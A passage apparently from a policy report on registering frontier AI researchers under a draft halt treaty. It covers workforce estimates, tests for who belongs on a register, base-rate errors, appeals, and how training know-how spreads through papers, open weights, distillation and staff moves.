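| Tencent, a Chinese technology company | 300,000 | Researchers and practitioners, including some with only basic skills |
| Diffbot, an AI company | More than 700,000 | People skilled in machine learning, some at a basic level |

The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest. Element AI thought that only about a quarter of the 22,000 people in its estimate, roughly 5,500, knew the technology well enough to help a team take it from research to application. The similarity to the draft treaty's 5,000 is a coincidence, because Element AI was looking at the whole field of AI in 2018, most of which had nothing to do with training very large models. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that no single number is correct, because the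 relevant skills depend on the kind of AI work.

### Where these people are

All six companies in the contributor count are American or Chinese. If both governments cooperated under the draft treaty, they could reach most of the people in the count through companies under their own jurisdiction, although some of those companies' staff work in other countries. The count is also incomplete. The A.X reports name 68 people with experience of a national model project in South Korea, and none of the six lists comes from a South Korean company.

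The three American companies account for 2,164 of the credits and the three Chinese companies for 544, but the United States does not necessarily have four times as many capable people. Google's lists are unusually long, and without them the American total falls to 1,029. DeepSeek-V3 also at least matched Llama 3, with roughly a third as many names on its report. Chinese labs may have smaller teams, or they may credit only people closer to the work, and the totals don't show which.

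A company's home country is also a poor guide to its employees' nationality. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that immigrants made up 59% of the computer scientists with doctorates who worked in the United States, and 51% of those with master's degrees. Around 80% of people who earned doctorates in AI-related fields at American universities had stayed in the country. These figures are several years old and cover a much wider group than frontier researchers, but they suggest that an American register would include many people who have another country they could return to.

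Information about China is poorer. In 2019 Zwetsloot and colleagues found no credible estimate of the size of the Chinese AI workforce. Element AI had relied on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, which relatively few people in China used, and Diffbot's data on China was also thin. Counting conference-paper authors misses company researchers, who have less reason to publish. This gap is serious for an agreement between two governments that distrust each other, because American inspectors would have few independent figures to check a Chinese list against, particularly for people working in secret.

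### Which number to use

Each estimate is useful for a different decision.

| Question | Best available figure | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| How many people could lead a frontier project now? | About 100 to a few hundred | Informed opinion, from insiders who may influence one another |
| How many would greatly strengthen such a project? | About 500 more | One person's opinion |
| How many have recently worked on a model at a leading lab? | Roughly 5,000 to 10,000 | Part count, part guess |
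| How many could a lab recruit and train? | Tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands | Rough judgement |
| How many know the basics? | Millions to tens of millions | Overlapping totals of users, students and programmers |

The most useful size for a first register is 5,000 to 10,000 people. The lower end is the draft's estimate, and the upper end allows for Google's longer list and for companies that don't name their contributors. A register of this size would include some people who know very little about training, but it should include most of the few hundred who could lead a project, without requiring officials to identify them in advance. Interviewing 10,000 people once a year would mean 40 interviews every working day, which two large governments could manage.

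A much shorter list would cost less and intrude on fewer people. But Luan never said who his 150 were, and another expert would probably choose a somewhat different 150. A list of 70,000 conference attendees would consist almost entirely of people irrelevant to frontier training.

Even with the 5,000 figure, a ban could leave enough researchers at work to be dangerous. Scher guesses that 1% to 10% of the effort would survive a ban. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, 50 to 500 would still be at work. By comparison, the core team behind A.X K1 had 25 people.

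Governments could stop relying on acknowledgements by ordering AI companies to hand over staff lists and records of who worked on each training run. This would settle most of the uncertainty about Anthropic, xAI and Google within weeks. Uncertainty would remain about researchers who had already left the companies, academics, and anyone whose government wanted to keep them hidden.

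## Deciding who belongs on a register

A register needs a rule that two officials could apply to the same person and get the same answer. The rule could be based on a person's employer, job, access to a model's weights or code, publications, past work on very large training runs, exam results, or own declaration. Each of these tests would include some people who don't belong on the register and leave out some who do.

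Whether it is a mistake to list or omit someone depends on the register's purpose. A government protecting a national lead wants to list people who know how to train AI, while one enforcing a halt may also worry about people who could reach superintelligence by another route. Scher and colleagues would allow restrictions on brain-inspired AI, the mapping of brain connections and older rule-based AI if any of these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

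Six imaginary people show how the tests differ:

- A run lead directs the pre-training of a frontier model at a leading lab.
- A cluster engineer keeps the chips working during that training run. She works for the cloud company that rents them to the lab.
- A data specialist at the lab chooses which text goes into the model, and in what proportions.
- A doctoral student has written one influential paper on faster training, which he tested on eight chips. He has never worked at a lab.
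- A founder directed his company's first large training runs and left three years ago.
- An academic works on AI modelled on the brain, using ordinary university computers.

The run lead and the data specialist clearly have training know-how. The founder has some, though part of it is probably out of date. The cluster engineer is harder to classify, because a large run depends on people like her but she could have learned many of her skills in any big data centre. The student and the academic matter mainly under a halt.

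### What employers' records can prove

Payroll and tax records show who works for a leading lab now. A test based on them would also list the lab's lawyers, recruiters and cooks. It would miss the founder who used to work there, and the cluster engineer only because a different company pays her. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes Chinese start-ups that can rent computing from Alibaba or ByteDance but increasingly build their own data centres. Of two engineers doing the same job, the test could therefore list the one employed by the start-up and miss the one employed by its cloud provider. Counting past employers as well would add the founder, along with everyone who ever left the lab's sales department.

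A test of job role looks more precise. The evidence would be personnel files and organisation charts, but job titles are often vague. Many researchers and engineers at American labs have the title "member of technical staff". Contributor lists show more clearly who does what. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open American model, lists five people for setting up and supporting the computers, separately from 14 who worked on architecture, infrastructure and training methods. An official could use that division to leave the cluster engineer off the register.

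The division between roles disappears on a smaller team. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same four people under all five of its training tasks, which include checking the architecture, tuning the connections between chips and emergency debugging. A secret project would probably look more like this than like Google, so a test based on roles would work worst on the projects where registration matters most.

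Limiting the test to senior staff would also miss people. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, credits 35 people with work on data. It lists one as the lead for both pre-training and mid-training data, but six others also worked on the data for every stage. Any of the seven could probably tell a rival a lot about how the data fitted together.

Access is easier to prove, because a company's computers record who can open the weights or the training code. The proposed vetting of laboratory staff is based on access. As a test of know-how, access wrongly includes security administrators who can open every file but could not train a model, and it misses the founder, whose access ended when he left. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone can get them, so the test for open models has to rely on access to unpublished code and data.

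Another test is whether someone worked on a model whose training exceeded a computing threshold. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training logs and cloud bills could show which past runs exceeded 10^24, and staff records could show who worked on them. This test can include an engineer who worked on the computing cluster, regardless of employer, as well as someone who spent a week checking the model's Portuguese.

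The threshold would become less useful with time. By the draft's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a team could match it after two years with about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, and none of its members would qualify for the register. After a ban, the qualifying work would be illegal, so nobody could lawfully join the list. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 would fix both problems but include far more people, since 16 H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week.

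### What author lists can prove

Authorship is the only test a foreign government could apply without the company's help. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart used a similar test for research in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), written for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They looked up the careers of everyone credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found 356 people, up from 223 a year earlier, despite a stricter rule for inclusion, and could establish affiliations for only 271. Thirty-one people appeared on all seven papers.

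Those 31 would be a good start for a short register, but the longer list would need a lot of cleaning. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 318 names, including 48 business and compliance staff. Ten of the other 270, who are researchers and engineers, appear only with initials, and a border officer could do little with an initial and a common surname. One full name appears twice, presumably for two people. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also credits data annotators, many of whom may know little about the rest of the training.

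Paper credits sometimes omit names or give false ones. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that some of its authors appear under internal company aliases. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) thanks seven supporting teams but names only the team leaders. Companies could also stop publishing credits, as some already have, and would have a strong reason to if a credit could put an employee on a register.

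The doctoral student is not on any company's list. A test that counted influential papers would include him, but influence is a poor measure of know-how. Median citations among the DeepSeek authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers quickly took up the company's work. A cut-off of 500 citations would have added the typical author to the register between 2025 and 2026, even if they had learned nothing new.

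### Exams and self-declaration

An exam would measure skill directly, but exams work for doctors because candidates want to pass. A researcher facing interviews and travel limits would want to fail. The run lead could do so on purpose, and an examiner can't easily tell real ignorance from pretence. A few hours of questions would also test little tacit knowledge, such as how to rescue a failing run on 20,000 chips, so the student might pass after reading widely.

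Scher expects an agreement to require self-declaration, which needs only a signed form. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), by GAO, the office that audits American federal agencies, shows how a similar system worked for weapons scientists. From 1994 the US Department of Energy topped up the salaries of scientists in the former Soviet Union so that they would not sell their skills. Proposals sorted participants by whether they had direct weapons experience, indirect experience with the underlying technologies, or neither. To be paid, scientists had to declare their own experience. The director of their institute and then a government ministry certified the declaration.

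GAO examined 97 projects with complete payment records. Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472, or 54%, had never claimed any weapons experience. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The department's guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. About 15% of participants were born in 1970 or later and were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

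The department paid these people even though they had truthfully claimed no experience on their forms, and it had little means of checking those who did claim it. Russia refused to supply résumés, and three American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds. Participant lists also changed after approval. One project proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152, and GAO found no sign in the files that the department had reviewed the additions.

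A country under inspection may gain by leaving names off a register, unlike the institutes in that programme, which gained money by adding them. In December 2002, UN inspectors asked Iraq for the names of people associated with its weapons programmes, and IAEA (2002) reported receiving over 500, including nuclear staff. *More Work Remains on Iraqi Disarmament, Blix Says* (2003) reports the chief inspector's assessment a month later that Iraq had supplied some 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, although earlier inspectors had interviewed or knew of more than 3,500 people. Iraq then added about 80 names, but the list still covered roughly a seventh of the known total.

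The short list did not prove that Iraq had a hidden arsenal, and investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion that March. But without an independent list, the inspectors could not have seen that Iraq's was short. Author lists from AI papers could provide a similar check. They are too messy to use for deciding who belongs on a register, but they could show that a company or government had left out 200 people.

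### The six people compared

The table shows whether each test would put each person on the register. "Unclear" means the answer depends on the exact wording or on facts that vary between companies.

| Test | Run lead | Cluster engineer | Data specialist | Doctoral student | Founder | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a leading lab now | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has worked at one in the past five years | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
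| Current job in model training | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access to weights or training code | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Credit on a frontier model | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Work on a model above 10^24 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Exam in training large models | If she tries | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | If he tries | No |
| Self-declaration | If honest | Unclear | If honest | Unclear | If honest | Unclear |

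Almost any test covers the run lead, so the choice between tests matters mostly for the other five. The founder's case shows why a register needs past records, and the cluster engineer's case shows why those records should list who worked on each training run as well as who was on the payroll. No test clearly covers the academic. Scher and colleagues accept that work on alternative kinds of AI might involve only a few researchers and common hardware, which would make it hard to detect. A government worried about this would do better to monitor research on those topics than to broaden a test of training know-how until it covered much of a computer science department.

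### Why a good test can produce a bad list

Suppose officials screen 70,000 people, about the number who attend top AI conferences, and 1,000 of them belong on the register. Their test catches 90% of those who belong and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly lists 900 people and misses 100. It also wrongly lists 3,450 of the other 69,000, so only about 21% of the 4,350 people on the register belong there.

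This is the base-rate problem: when few candidates qualify, even a small error rate among the rest produces more wrong names than right ones. If N is the number of candidates, q the number who truly qualify, c the share of those the test catches and w the share of the others it wrongly flags, then:

Share of entries that are right = cq / (cq + w(N − q))

The next table keeps c at 90% and w at 5% for each test and varies the other values. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones could be much worse.

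| Situation | Right names | Wrong names | Share right | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 candidates, 1,000 qualify | 900 | 3,450 | 21% | 100 |
| 5,000 candidates, 1,000 qualify | 900 | 200 | 82% | 100 |
| 5,000 candidates, but 200 of the 1,000 are outside this group | 720 | 210 | 77% | 280 |
| 70,000 candidates, 150 qualify | 135 | 3,493 | 4% | 15 |
| 70,000 candidates, 1,000 qualify, and two tests must both flag a person | 810 | 173 | 82% | 190 |
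| 70,000 candidates, 1,000 qualify, and either of two tests is enough | 990 | 6,728 | 13% | 10 |

Cutting the pool to 5,000 people, roughly the technical staff of the leading labs, raises the share of flagged people who belong on the register from 21% to 82%. The test itself is no more accurate, but there are fewer unsuitable people to flag by mistake. However, this pool selects people by where they work. If 200 of the people who qualify have left the labs or never worked at one, officials will not screen them, and the number missed rises from 100 to 280.

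Requiring two tests to agree works about as well in theory, but the figures in the last two rows hold only if the tests' errors are unrelated. Employment records and author lists often come from the same company, so a company that wanted to hide someone could leave that person out of both.

How many mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to the people listed. If they only have to attend a yearly interview, wrongly listing 3,450 people leads to about 14 unnecessary interviews every working day, which is wasteful but bearable. An exit ban would wrongly stop those 3,450 people from leaving the country. A government could use a loose test for light duties and a much stricter one for anything that affects a person's job or freedom to travel.

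### Listing teams and organisations

All these tests apply to one person at a time, but teams train frontier models. Even a single technical change can need several kinds of specialist. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia paper on training with four-bit numbers, lists 38 people under number formats and evaluation, and 28 under software support and performance. Only seven are in both groups, and the paper lists separate groups for infrastructure and leadership.

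Each of these specialists takes only part of the know-how when they leave. A run lead without good cluster engineers may lose weeks to hardware failures, and she may not know why the data specialist rejected a particular source. The shared code and records of failed experiments stay with the company, at least legally. Six people who have already worked together on a run could be much more useful to a secret project than six equally skilled strangers, but an alphabetical register would not show who had worked together.

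Listing organisations avoids much of the base-rate problem. Officials would have to judge perhaps a few dozen labs and cloud companies, which have addresses, accounts and staff who can answer questions. Scher suggests requiring high-risk organisations to keep auditable records of meetings, code changes and computing work, and to hand over selected ones on request. He also suggests regular statements, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that their organisation is doing no restricted research. The statements would take little effort, but he thinks they would not work against a highly competent violator.

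A list of organisations would miss people who leave them. DeepSeek marked ten of its 270 researchers and engineers as having left by the time it published the V4 report. The list would also miss a team of four working in a rented office.

Listing organisations first and individuals second is probably better. Each lab would keep a record of who worked on each large training run, what they did and with whom, and cloud companies would do the same for their own staff. Inspectors could check these records without the state keeping a file on every employee. A person would go on the government's register only after leaving for an employer outside the system, and only if the record showed substantial work on training. The run lead, data specialist and cluster engineer would appear only in company records for now, the founder would be on the register, and the student and the academic would be in neither.

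### Who decides, and how to appeal

Employers know best who did what, but they shouldn't have the final say on who is registered. A company could nominate an engineer to make her harder for a competitor to hire, or leave out a top researcher to spare him the restrictions. A government agency can be more neutral, though it depends on the company for facts. South Korea officially designates specialists in strategic technologies, which shows that a state can make such decisions.

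Sharing the decision too widely is also risky, because each reviewer can assume that another has done the checking. The American programme for weapons scientists had eight to ten stages of review. Senior staff at five national laboratories told GAO that they lacked the time or means to verify credentials and thought this was mainly the department's job, but the department usually checked only the key scientists. Two of the three organisations that made the payments said they did not or could not verify backgrounds. The third relied on institute directors and interviewed a sample of participants each year.

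One domestic agency should be responsible for every entry, and it should rely on facts supplied by employers, who would face penalties for false statements. Under an international agreement, foreign inspectors would also need a way to argue that a name was missing. Because the draft treaty gives monitored researchers no right of appeal, each country would have to create its own appeals process.

Before a person could appeal, the agency would have to tell them which test they met and show them the record it relied on. Many mistakes would be simple, such as confusing two researchers with the same name or mistaking a lawyer's credit for an engineer's, and the agency could correct these itself within a few weeks. Harder cases would go to an independent panel with at least one member who understood model training, and then to a court. The cluster engineer, for instance, might argue that she replaced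 broken machines and never saw the training code, which the panel could settle in an afternoon by checking her access logs.

The agency should have to prove that someone belongs on the register, because nobody can prove that they don't know something. This is a strong reason to prefer tests based on records. A panel can check whether someone worked on a particular training run, but it would struggle to review an official's opinion that a student was talented enough to be dangerous.

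The quality of the test also determines whether appeals are practical. If half of the 3,450 people wrongly listed in the first example appealed, panels would face 1,725 cases, or about seven every working day for a year. If 200 people were wrongly listed and half appealed, panels would face 100 cases.

Two difficulties would remain even with a good panel. The first is that some evidence might come from foreign intelligence, which the agency would not want to disclose. In some immigration cases, Britain lets a security-cleared lawyer see the secret material and argue for the person, but the lawyer can't freely discuss the case with them after seeing it. The second is whether to enforce a travel limit while an appeal is pending. Suspending the limit would let a run lead board a plane before the hearing, but enforcing it could make a wrongly listed student lose a job abroad. Delaying travel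 briefly and holding the hearing during the delay would limit both harms, but only if the panel had few enough cases to meet the deadline.

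## How fast training know-how spreads beyond the leading labs

Researchers measure lag, the time between a capability first appearing at a leading lab and another developer reproducing it, because nobody can measure training know-how directly. Some compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others compare American models with Chinese ones. These comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Recent estimates of the lag range from about six weeks to ten months.

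### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI puts test results on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models that took different tests. The method comes from educational testing. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a simple version when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's ability. Epoch AI's index also gives each test a number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

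Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and looks back from a given day to the first closed model with an equal or higher score. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which are private, so developers cannot train on those questions. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies Epoch AI's method to hacking skills alone.

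| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
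| Barry | Hacking skills of open-weight and closed models, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report imply a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate of eight months is hard to dismiss, even though it is part of the leading country's government.

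Changes to an index can have a similar effect. The entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), writes that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth to twelfth on a popular ranking after the organisers added harder and more private tests. Newer American models probably account for some of the fall. A small gap in scores can also correspond to a large gap in time. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, while CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek eight months behind.

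The trend is also unclear. Epoch AI's average gap for open-weight models was three months in October 2025 and has widened slightly since. In hacking, a British government institute found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder.

All these figures count from public release, but a lab may use a model privately for months before that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was better by Raschka's measure, 148 days later. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that Anthropic's staff had had access since 24 February to Mythos Preview, a model of about the same ability as Fable 5. Counting from that date makes the gap 253 days. This may be too long, because Anthropic could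 have improved the model before announcing it, and Moonshot presumably had its model for a while before release too.

### Three replications

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, in a paper with 31 authors, but did not release the weights. Two years later Meta published OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to replicate GPT-3. Its paper had 19 authors, and the training used 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Other companies had trained comparable models sooner without trying to replicate GPT-3 exactly. Ben Cottier studied these projects in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that the main obstacle had been getting access to computing power, followed by a shortage of machine-learning and engineering skill.

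Know-how spread much faster in the next case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and published little about its training. DeepSeek released R1 with its weights in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. It is unclear how many people worked on R1, but DeepSeek had credited 199 on V3, the model it built R1 from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 operations and o1's at about 4 × 10^25, although the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o.

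DeepSeek had a head start that Meta lacked, because it already had a strong general model and only had to reproduce the step that turned such a model into a reasoning model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes this step as relying heavily on reinforcement learning. Several other labs also produced reasoning models within months of o1.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the main example from 2026. The company had credited 168 people on its earlier Kimi K2. It announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model that powerful until early 2027. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and scaling01 found that it was about a month and a half behind on the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

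K3 did less well on broader tests. Using an early estimate of K3's position on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months. British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models. Anthropic's chief executive had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites K3 as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink. The government tests suggest the chief executive was roughly right about hacking, even though K3 had nearly caught up in other kinds of work.

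Moonshot's K2.5, released in January 2026, gives a better idea of how much computing a follower needs. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, against 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. On these figures, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

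These cases make copying look easier than it is, because people write about the copies that succeed. Nobody has a good count of the teams that tried to match o1 and failed. The fast copies also came from companies that already had thousands of chips and trained staff.

### Routes out of a laboratory

Published papers reach the most people. Moonshot, for example, published one of K3's techniques before it released the model, and the technique matched standard results with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The leading companies also read and benefit from such papers. Even an announcement with no technical detail helps competitors, because it shows them that something works. Before o1, a lab that spent a large share of its chips on reasoning was gambling that the problem had a solution, which o1's announcement then confirmed.

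Open code and weights contain details that a paper might leave out. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes K3's structure from the configuration file that Moonshot released with the weights. The model has 93 layers, of which 69 use a method that needs less computation for long texts and 24 use a more thorough one. It also has 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time. An engineer can copy those choices in an afternoon. The file doesn't show how Moonshot chose its data, which designs it rejected or what went wrong during training.

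Published weights also let a team skip pre-training, which is usually the most expensive stage. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and gave it much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Another company with enough chips could download K3 and try the same thing. It would need people who understood post-training, but not anyone who had led a pre-training run.

Few companies publish their failed experiments, but staff who change employer take that experience with them. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer, as an example of knowledge reaching a lab with less computing power. But researchers also move the other way, and the richest labs can pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions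 stay there. Job moves may therefore bring as much know-how into the leading labs as they take out.

A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens (word fragments). Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

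Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, and considers it the most convincing explanation of how labs with few chips keep up. But its evidence is thin, because the gain varies greatly between tests. A company that relies on distillation also can't copy a model its developer keeps private, and usually still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design work rather than distillation. The commentator 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence for Moonshot's claim, but the company could have trained on answers it collected earlier. Distillation transfers capability more than know-how. A team that trains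 on Claude's answers learns how to collect and filter them, but may learn very little about how Anthropic made Claude.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working model without training one, while stealing documents and code comes closer to acquiring know-how. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Such files could save a competitor a lot of design work, but the competitor would still need engineers to build and run the system. Undiscovered thefts leave no public record, so it is impossible to say how much of the spread they explain.

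AI assistants are the newest way for training know-how to spread. They can supply skills that used to require a specialist, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out its calculations. A slow kernel makes every experiment slower and more expensive. scaling01 reports that K3 matched Fable 5 at the frontier on a test of kernel writing. A team with no kernel specialist can now download K3, if it has the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

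Smaller assistants will probably do the same work before long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Once an assistant runs on a private computer, its developer can't withdraw it or see what people use it for.

AI assistants also help the leading labs, which have the best assistants and the most chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the resulting gains in research speed were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. Models have improved a lot since then. Assistants could therefore make it much easier to train a model as good as today's while the leading labs pull further ahead.

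### What documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a country could not build a nuclear weapon from documents alone. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement as well as equations and computer programs. The programs simplified the physics, so a designer needed experience to know when to trust the results.

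MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued that if written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, later countries should have done it much faster than the first. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain took until 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped and the experienced designers died without training successors, the bomb would be partly "uninvented", and a later government would have to repeat much of the original work.

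The delays are weaker evidence than the interviews, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken time even with perfect knowledge. Measuring AI know-how by lag has the same problem, because a lab that knows how to train a model may still have to wait for chips.

AI training depends partly on this kind of judgement. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and testing every idea at full scale would cost too much, so someone has to decide which ones to test further. A researcher who has watched many ideas fail will probably choose better than one who has only read about the successes.

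Keeping a large training run going takes practice too. Meta's team restarted the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures, and replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's error suddenly jumped, the engineers had to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy of the model or change a setting. Meta published the team's logbook, so later engineers could read what the team had tried and learn some of this tacit knowledge from it.

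MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that trail the leading labs, use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that public documents don't contain a complete training recipe, because a company that only wanted to copy one could skip most of those experiments. However, some of the experiments may be attempts to invent new methods rather than to fill gaps in the literature.

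People can probably learn to train large AI models much faster than they can learn to design nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, whereas an AI team can run many small experiments in a week and keep a complete record of each. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released R1 less than two years later. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to delay skilled engineers with a large cluster by months rather than a decade. A group without a cluster would have much more trouble, because people can't learn to rescue a training run on 20,000 chips by practising on eight.

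AI is also less likely to be uninvented. During a long halt, engineers would get out of practice and some would retire, but the weights, code and logs would remain. AI assistants trained on this material could teach the next generation of engineers.

### Copying and advancing

A team trying to reproduce last year's model knows that it can be done and roughly how large the model has to be, and can compare its results with the original's. It mainly needs good engineers who can run a cluster, prepare data and follow published methods, with a few experienced people to catch expensive mistakes.

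A team trying to advance the frontier doesn't know which ideas will work, so it needs researchers who are good at choosing experiments and enough chips to test their choices at scale. Epoch AI notes that companies with a lot of computing power developed modern transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with size. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Labs behind the frontier also innovate, as DeepSeek did with more efficient methods for running models and for reinforcement learning, but so far they have not taken the overall lead.

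Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. But once a company catches up with a paused leader, it has no new papers to learn from, no stronger model to distil and no fresh proof of what is possible. It might then progress much more slowly, and would need researchers who can advance the frontier. A country outside an agreement could therefore match the last permitted models fairly quickly but still take years to go much beyond them.

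Some training skills may spread faster than others. thezvi judged that K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. A possible explanation is that a developer that is behind can learn a lot about post-training from another model's answers. Those answers reveal less about pre-training, which also requires more computing power.

### Why lag is a poor measure of know-how

A lab can fall behind because its people know less or because it has fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of the lag this gap alone could cause.

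Suppose two labs have equal know-how, but one has R times as much compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and better algorithms keep cutting the amount needed threefold, the leader's training becomes about 15 times as effective each year. The poorer lab will match the leader's present model after:

Lag in years = ln R / ln 15

If the poorer lab has a third of the leader's computing (R = 3), it lags by about five months. With a tenth, the lag is ten months, and with a thirtieth it is fifteen. These figures depend on the rate of algorithmic progress and assume that the poorer lab's computing grows as fast as the leader's.

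Most of the measured lags are shorter than ten months. The shortage of chips could therefore explain the whole gap between Chinese and American labs, so the gap is not evidence that Chinese engineers know less. Moonshot's K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute. Equal know-how alone would predict a lag of almost eleven months. Distillation probably explains some of the difference, and Moonshot may also have used its chips more efficiently.

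More computing power doesn't guarantee a shorter lag. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have fewer people with the right experience, or it may have chosen to build a cheaper model.

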